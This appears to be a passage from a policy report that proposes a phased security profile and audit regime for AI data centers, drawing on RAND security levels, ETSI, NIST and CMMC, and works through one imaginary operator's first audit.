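A profile should give a data center's auditor the right to test systems as well as access to materials, because the right to read a network diagram doesn't clearly include the right to connect a laptop and try to reach a BMC. It can let the operator control what leaves the building, but the auditor has to choose which doors, machines and days to examine. In a hall built to the SL5 draft, the auditor might also need a security clearance. If a site is too secret for any private firm, the government should supply the assessors, as the Pentagon does for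 CMMC Level 3.

The finished report can be almost as sensitive as the building, because a list of servers with outdated firmware, or of doors where guards respond slowly, would save an attacker months of work. SB 315 requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It exempts the unredacted version and the auditor's working papers from public-records requests. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so this copy needs protection too. The report must also list the people who carried out the audit. Their names should be redacted, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to find people who know where the weaknesses are.

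Redaction may also keep officials from ever reading the most serious finding, because the state agency and the attorney general receive redacted copies too. A better approach would let a cleared official read the full version on site and confirm that the redactions don't hide a failure. The public version could then give the date, the parts of the building covered, the overall result, and the number of serious gaps still open, without identifying any machine.

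### The case against mandates

Industry groups object mainly to the cost of conflicting rules. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argues that complying with contradictory state laws is expensive and hurts startups, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Supporters of Illinois's SB 315 partly agree. Daniel Didech, its chief House sponsor, told the same reporters that he would prefer strong federal regulation to 50 state laws.

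So far, the state laws conflict less than the objection suggests. Latham & Watkins finds the Illinois, California and New York laws similar enough that existing compliance programs should need only modest changes until the audits begin. Illinois will also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule if that rule includes independent audits. A shared profile would further reduce compliance costs if each state accepted the same audit report.

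Small operators have a stronger complaint about the cost of audits. SB 315 exempts developers below a revenue threshold from its audit, but the same threshold would work badly for data centers. A company with $20 million in revenue might host a copy of a frontier model, and a thief could steal the weights there instead of from the laboratory's main site. The requirements should depend on what a data center stores. A small host could keep the lighter requirements by declining to store protected weights, and one that chose to store them could include the cost of the audit in its price.

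A statute can require compliance with the current edition of a profile, including the numbers in its annex. This would address opponents' further objection that laws can't keep up with AI. Legislators would have to trust the profile's maintainers, and might want a right to reject changes that weaken a requirement.

SB 315 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer can loosen its framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. If a developer extended its deadline for critical firmware fixes from 14 days to 60, its customers and auditor could see the new deadline and the justification for it.

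## A three-phase profile assembled from the cases

A security profile must be written before a law or contract can require operators to follow it. The existing documents contain enough material for a rough version, but its writers would first have to settle several points on which the documents differ.

### Where the cases agree and differ

Most of the cases start from a general catalogue of controls. The Foundation for American Innovation, Thiergart and colleagues and FedRAMP all build on SP 800-53, and Guo and Tomlinson plan to draw on the supercomputer overlay, which adapts the same catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues chose SP 800-53 because high-security organizations already use it, and because an overlay shows readers only what is new. RAND's security levels and ETSI's specification start from threats instead, so somebody would have to match their items to the catalogue by hand.

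Grading protection by the attacker it must withstand is also common, usually on RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5. CMMC grades by the sensitivity of the information, and ETSI doesn't grade at all. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report, calls the benchmarks for each level preliminary, but they are good enough for sorting requirements into phases.

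The documents written specifically for AI data centers call for special care with the model weights and the management plane. The table lists the main differences.

| Case | Main concern | Tenants | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Theft and sabotage during training | One | Left open |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Theft, tampering and outages | Many | Automated, continuous logging |
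| RAND's levels | Theft of weights | Left open | Outside tests without a pass mark |
| ETSI | Theft, tampering and interrupted training | Many | Left open |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Theft, sabotage and outages, unranked | One company | Self-certification, then continuous attestation |
| CMMC | Leaks of government information | Left open | An assessment every few years |
| FedRAMP 20x | Security of cloud services | Many | Automated tests every few days |

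The profile could require the model owner to state in writing, before the first audit, whether theft or outage is the greater concern in each hall, since no single ranking suits every building. A laboratory would normally put theft first in a training hall, while a hospital that depends on a model would put outages first. Even where theft comes first, some actions have to stay quick. In its discussion of two-person approval, NIST warns about situations that need an immediate response for safety. One technician should therefore be able to shut off a leaking cooling pipe, even though transferring model weights should require approval from two people.

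The profile below assumes one tenant, the simplest case. A shared building needs extra rules. ETSI requires a fixed quota for each tenant on a shared accelerator and recommends that tenants manage their own encryption keys. Guo and Tomlinson mention malicious power and thermal attacks, presumably jobs designed to overload the electricity supply or the cooling. A memory quota wouldn't stop those, so each tenant also needs a power limit.

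The profile can combine automated and manual checks. Software can test network rules every day, and a person can inspect the doors and interview the guards once a year. Guo and Tomlinson recommend "verification-by-design", which means building tests and compliance reports into a data center from the earliest stages. This is easy to require of a new building, but an older one may need a year or two of manual tests first.

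### The illustrative profile

The profile in the next table is illustrative, and no organization has adopted it as a standard. Phase 1 contains practices that operators can follow now and corresponds roughly to SL2. Phase 2 is meant to stop organized crime and ordinary state operations (SL3 and SL4). Phase 3 is meant to stop top-priority state operations (SL5).

Phase 1 would apply to every facility that stores unpublished weights, phase 2 to those with a frontier model, and phase 3 only to models that need SL5. A dagger marks a number or deadline that is assumed rather than taken from a source. The last column gives the sources for each phase in order, separated by semicolons.

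| Family | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A personal account and hardware security key for every administrator; no direct remote login as root | Every user, device and program proves its identity for each connection outside the accelerator network | Accelerators also verify each other before exchanging data | RAND's levels and ETSI; Guo and Tomlinson; Thiergart and colleagues |
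| Management plane | No BMC answers except through the guarded gateway | The gateway runs on dedicated, attested hardware | Accelerators keep the server out of protected memory, even if an attacker controls the server | Foundation for American Innovation; RAND's levels; Thiergart and colleagues |
| Weights and checkpoints | A list of every copy, all encrypted, with at most 10† people able to read them | Decryption only on designated accelerators; researchers' total output below 1% of the model's size a year | Isolated enclaves that run only signed code | Foundation for American Innovation and RAND's baseline; ETSI and RAND's levels; Thiergart and colleagues |
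| Firmware | Secure boot; critical fixes within 14 days† | Signed measurements from every device that handles protected weights; critical fixes within 7 days | Accelerators that detect tampering and erase their secrets | ETSI; Guo and Tomlinson and RAND's levels; Thiergart and colleagues |
| Network exits | Everything leaves through logged transfer machines, at up to 1 gigabit per second† | At most 1 megabit per second† for all copies of a model together, and detection of theft within 24 hours† | At most 10 kilobits per second†, enforced by hardware | Guo and Tomlinson; Guo and Tomlinson; Thiergart and colleagues |
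| Physical site | A second factor at critical doors; recordings and access logs for 90 days | Protection against simple electromagnetic eavesdropping; guards reach an alarm within 15 minutes† | Windowless, shielded rooms and shielded racks; guards within 5 minutes | RAND's baseline; RAND's levels; Thiergart and colleagues |
| Personnel | Training in incident reporting for staff and contractors; accounts closed on the day somebody leaves† | Background checks; a team that can suspend access when warning signs appear | New checks every 13 months for people in charge of weights; two authorized people always present | RAND's baseline; RAND's levels and Thiergart and colleagues; Thiergart and colleagues |
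| Recovery | At most 30 minutes† of lost training after a server fails; a new off-site checkpoint every 24 hours† | Training resumes at another site within 24 hours†, from a checkpoint at most 6 hours† old | A second site at the same level, with checkpoints at most 48 hours† old | ETSI; SP 800-53; Thiergart and colleagues |

Phase 2 makes several of ETSI's recommendations mandatory, including decryption tied to designated accelerators and prompt detection of intrusions. Basing the второй phase on existing recommendations is convenient because designers of AI platforms can already read what it will require.

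Phase 2 also spans two of RAND's attacker classes, and only the defences against the stronger class require changes to the building and the machines. The phase therefore needs two deadlines, with the rules on buildings and special hardware taking effect later than the rest.

AI agents have no row of their own because their rules belong in several other rows. The agents' tools need separate accounts with no access to stored weights, the environments they run in need the same tests of network exits, and the recovery drills should include shutting the agents down. These rules should be in phase 1.

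### How fast data may leave

The limits on network exits follow from the earlier example of a thief who needs only 200 gigabytes of a 2-terabyte model. An ordinary state operation lasts about a year, so the limit would have to be about 51 kilobits per second to keep that much from leaving in that time.

Phase 2 allows 20 times as much as phase 3 because it also relies on detection. At 1 megabit per second, 10.8 gigabytes can leave in a day, which is 5.4% of what the thief needs, so the thief gets very little if staff notice the transfer within 24 hours. In phase 3 the attacker may go unnoticed for years, so the limit has to work without detection.

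These limits suit training sites. A site that serves 100,000 people at once, each receiving five words a second, needs about 25 megabits per second for text alone. At that speed the thief would have the 200 gigabytes in under 18 hours, but less than 1 gigabyte if staff stopped the transfer after five minutes. A serving site should therefore be allowed a faster connection but held to a much stricter detection deadline. To claim phase 3, it would also need something like RAND's purpose-built design.

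The limits also conflict with the recovery requirements. At 1 megabit per second, a 2-terabyte checkpoint would take months to reach the backup site, but phase 2 requires a checkpoint no more than six hours old. Sending 2 terabytes every six hours takes about 740 megabits per second.

Phase 2 could allow a separate encrypted link for this, connecting only the two storage systems. Whoever controls the link could copy the whole model in a few hours, so the auditor should test both ends. Phase 3 would have to remove the link, since Thiergart and colleagues don't allow direct network connections between enclaves. Staff would instead carry the checkpoints on encrypted drives, which is why phase 3 allows the checkpoints to be two days old. An operator that moved from phase 2 to phase 3 would be better protected against theft but would lose more work in a disaster.

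### Measures and evidence

The management network, checkpoints and firmware already have sample requirements with thresholds and evidence. The next table provides them for four other families in phase 1.

| Family | Measure | Evidence | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network exits | Speed of a large dummy file on each route, and minutes until staff notice it | Logs from the transfer machines, and the auditor's own timing | The operator every three months†, and the auditor once a year without warning |
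| Physical site | Share of 60† randomly chosen door openings with both a recording and a log entry | The recordings and logs | The auditor, who picks the doors and times |
| Personnel | Hours between a person's departure and the closing of their last account | Departure dates from the personnel office, compared with account records | The auditor, on site, with numbers in place of names |
| Recovery | Minutes of work lost when a server fails, and the age of the newest off-site checkpoint | Job records and a timed drill | The auditor picks the server and the day, and the model owner confirms that training resumed correctly |

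The model owner has a role in the last row because the operator may not be able to tell whether a restored run is healthy. A job can restart on time from a damaged checkpoint and produce a useless model.

Under NIST's control on preventing data theft, organizations test their defenses at a frequency they choose. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues reprint that control and add the speed limit but don't set the frequency. Testing network exits every three months seems reasonable, since the test takes an afternoon.

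A sample of 60 door openings is large enough to find a broken camera or a careless guard, but not to catch someone who deleted one recording.

### Moving from one phase to the next

All of these dates are assumptions. Phase 1 would bind operators from July 2027. The first part of phase 2, which covers defenses against organized crime, would follow in July 2028, and the second part, which covers defenses against ordinary state operations, in July 2029. Facilities that expect to need phase 3 would have to be ready for it by the end of 2030, which is later than the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 for reasons related to chips.

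Phase 2 should start on its date even for operators that haven't passed phase 1. Otherwise an operator could postpone the harder requirements by failing the easier ones. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the threat grows with the capability of the models, so phase 2 should start early for an operator that receives its first frontier model before the date.

Whether a data center needs Phase 3 should depend on the model it hosts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their levels for algorithmic secrets as "conditional rather than prescriptive". They describe what would probably stop a given attacker, without telling every company to do it. Nevo likewise wants the country to have SL5 available in case it becomes strategically important. Many data centers may never need it.

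The trigger would be a capability test, such as whether the model can do most of a laboratory's research without help. In the SL5 draft, each company sets its own threshold, so a company could avoid the cost by setting it very high. The profile could make this harder by requiring companies to publish the threshold before training starts and to let an outside evaluator run the test.

Timing is a bigger problem, because an operator that is ready for phase 3 still has six months to switch it on, while training a model may take only three. If the operator tests only the finished model, its most valuable weights will spend six months under weaker protection. The six months should therefore start when the previous model comes close to the threshold. Sometimes the next model will be less capable than expected, and the operator will have made its researchers' work harder for nothing. The profile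 could then let the operator return to the previous phase once an outside evaluator confirms the result.

Exceptions need expiry dates that fit the phases. The periods in the sample requirements are assumptions too, although CMMC has a comparable 180-day limit for fixing minor gaps. A substitute control that stops a lone criminal may not stop a state, so every exception should also end when a new phase begins, even if its expiry date is later.

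This rule would affect old hardware most. For example, a three-year exemption granted in July 2027 for accelerators that can't sign measurements would end in July 2028 instead of July 2030, and the operator would have to show that those machines no longer handle protected weights.

People can need exceptions too. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access while a new employee is being vetted, as long as other safeguards make up for it. The profile should limit provisional access to 60 days†, or some employees could work for years before their checks are finished.

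### Why work on phase 3 starts in phase 1

An operator can write a new access policy in a week, but it can't add a security feature to an existing chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these features must be in the design before tapeout, when the chip maker sends the finished design to the factory. They advise companies to approach chip makers while the architecture is still open, because buyers can't influence it later.

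Suppose a new accelerator takes three years from that first conversation to delivery, and the operator needs another six months to test and install it. To be ready by the end of 2030, the operator has to send its requirements to the chip maker by mid-2027, when phase 1 begins. If the building takes two and a half years, construction can wait until mid-2028, a year after the chip requirements are due.

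Because there are so few suppliers, one operator's letter may not achieve much. A joint request from several laboratories and cloud companies would be harder to ignore. The profile could provide the wording for the request, so that every buyer asks for the same features.

Companies also need to make some decisions about the building early, because a site chosen next to a public road in 2027 will still be next to it in 2030. The SL5 draft recommends considering the layers of protection around a secure room when choosing the site, and planning the shielding into the construction as far as possible.

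However, Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how strong the rack shielding should be, whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether separate secure areas can share power, cooling and fire suppression. An operator that ordered everything now might buy the wrong racks.

Phase 1 should therefore require early commitments only where waiting would rule out an option. For a facility that expects to hold a model needing SL5, these commitments are a written request to the chip maker, a site with room for a separate building, and a floor that can carry shielded racks. The racks can be installed later. RAND wrote in 2024 that sufficient security might require investments "starting today", which was probably right for chips.

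### One operator's first audit

An imaginary operator shows how the rules would work together. It has one hall with 2,500 servers and 20,000 accelerators, all rented by one laboratory. The laboratory expects to train a model that needs SL5 before 2031. The phase 1 audit takes place in September 2027.

Suppose phase 1 has 50 requirements, 12 of which can't be postponed. To pass, the operator has to meet at least 40 of the 50 (80%), including all 12, and meet the rest within 180 days. CMMC's scoring is similar, except that it gives requirements different weights.

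The auditor starts with the purchase records, which list 2,512 servers. The operator's inventory lists 2,500. Nine of the missing 12 are in a storeroom waiting for repair, but three are running in a test rack that nobody added to the inventory. One of their BMCs answers a connection from the office network. The operator had tested its BMCs every week and found nothing, because the test covered only servers in the inventory.

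Next, the auditor asks for a list of all copies of the weights. The operator names 14, but the auditor finds a 15th in the storage logs. Eight months earlier, an engineer copied a checkpoint to a shared research drive to investigate a failed run, and 40 people can still read it.

The next tests go better. The auditor sends a 100-gigabyte dummy file out through a transfer machine, and staff stop the transfer after four minutes. By then a thief would have had 30 gigabytes, or 1.5% of a 2-terabyte model. When the auditor switches off a server, training resumes, having lost 22 minutes of work. The audit ends with six gaps.

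| Gap | Blocks a pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A BMC answers from the office network | Yes | It could lead to every other BMC |
| 40 people can read a checkpoint | Yes | The copy is as useful to a thief as the ones in protected storage |
| No written request to the chip maker | Yes | The operator can't make up the lost time later |
| Network cards on 100 servers are 20 days late for a routine update | No | The update doesn't fix a critical flaw |
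| One of 60 door recordings is missing | No | The access log for that door is complete |
| The newest off-site checkpoint is 31 hours old | No | A disaster would cost seven extra hours of work |

The operator meets 44 of the 50 requirements, or 88%, and fails.

The operator could reasonably complain about the BMC finding, since one mistake among 2,512 servers is a good record. The auditor would have recorded a pass if the operator's own weekly test had found the problem and staff had fixed it within 24 hours. The gap is blocking because the operator didn't know about it and had no way to find out.

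The missing request to the chip maker is the most debatable of the three, because it does not affect the hall's security in 2027. It prevents a pass only because the laboratory has said it will need phase 3. An operator that hosts small models for hospitals would have no such requirement.

The auditor also checks whether any of the smaller gaps affect the same system, and two do. The missing recording is from the door to the room with the test rack, so somebody could have entered and altered the three forgotten servers without appearing on camera. The auditor therefore asks the operator to read the firmware chips on all three before they go back into use.

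Repairs take a few weeks. Staff move the test rack behind the gateway, add it to the inventory and change the weekly test to search the network for unlisted devices. The operator sends the letter to the chip maker within days. Deleting the extra checkpoint takes a minute, but the operator also has to find out who read it. The access log goes back one year and shows that two people opened the copy, both to investigate the failed run. If the operator had kept the log for only 90 days, nobody could have determined who opened the copy during the first five months.

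In October the auditor returns, repeats the failed tests and picks new servers and doors to test. The operator passes, with three minor gaps to fix by April 2028. Three months after that, the first part of phase 2 begins, and the laboratory's researchers lose their direct access to the weights.
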